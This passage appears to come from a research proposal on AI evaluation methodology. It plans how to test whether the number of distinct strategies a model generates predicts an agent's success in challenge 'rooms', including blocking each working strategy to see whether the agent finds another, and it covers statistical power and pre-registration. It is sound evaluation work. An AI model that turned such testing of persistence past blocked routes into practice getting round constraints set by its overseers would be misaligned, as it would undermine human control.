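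To measure breadth, the researchers would give every model the same prompts and collect the same number of answers from each in fresh sessions. Scorers who did not know which model wrote each answer would group the strategies by mechanism and remove invalid ones. To measure execution, they would put each model into the rooms as an agent, in separate sessions and without its earlier list. After each success, they would block the strategy that had worked and see whether the agent could find another.

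An agent might fail because it lacks ideas or because it is clumsy. To tell these apart, the researchers could also hand each agent a working strategy and record how often it completes the steps. They could then estimate

Eₘ = β₀ + β₁Bₘ + β₂Gₘ + β₃Aₘ + εₘ,

where, for model m, E is its success in the rooms, B its breadth, G its general capability, A its success with a strategy it has received, and ε the remaining error. If β₁ is clearly above zero, breadth predicts success beyond what the other two measures predict. G should combine several tests instead of relying on a single exam.

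The study would need about 85 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a specificity of 0.3, and about 194 to have the same chance of detecting 0.2. The 55 models that Schapiro and colleagues tested would be enough only for a specificity of about 0.37 or more. Closely related models tend to behave alike, so 85 models from a handful of families would provide less information than 85 unrelated models.

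A correlation would still not show that more strategies cause success. The researchers could test this by giving the same agent lists of one, five or twenty strategies, drawn at random from a common pool, and comparing its success rates. To test whether breadth gives early warning, they could fit the equation to older models and check how well the breadth of each developer's previous model predicts its next model's success in the rooms.

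Carro and colleagues recommend treating evaluations as structured experiments, with significance tests and confidence intervals. Before collecting data, researchers measuring breadth should publish their definition of a distinct strategy, their prompts, their rules for excluding answers, and their planned analysis. Otherwise they could try several ways of grouping the answers and report only the one that makes breadth look most useful.

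Researchers should also say in advance what result would count against breadth as a warning sign. With 85 models, an estimated specificity of zero would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.21 to 0.21. That would rule out a strong relationship, and evaluators could stop treating breadth as a warning sign for tasks like these. It would also make a strong relationship less likely in laboratory work, where attempts are slower and failures are harder to interpret. If breadth did predict success in the rooms, researchers would still have to check whether it does in the specialist fields that worry evaluators.
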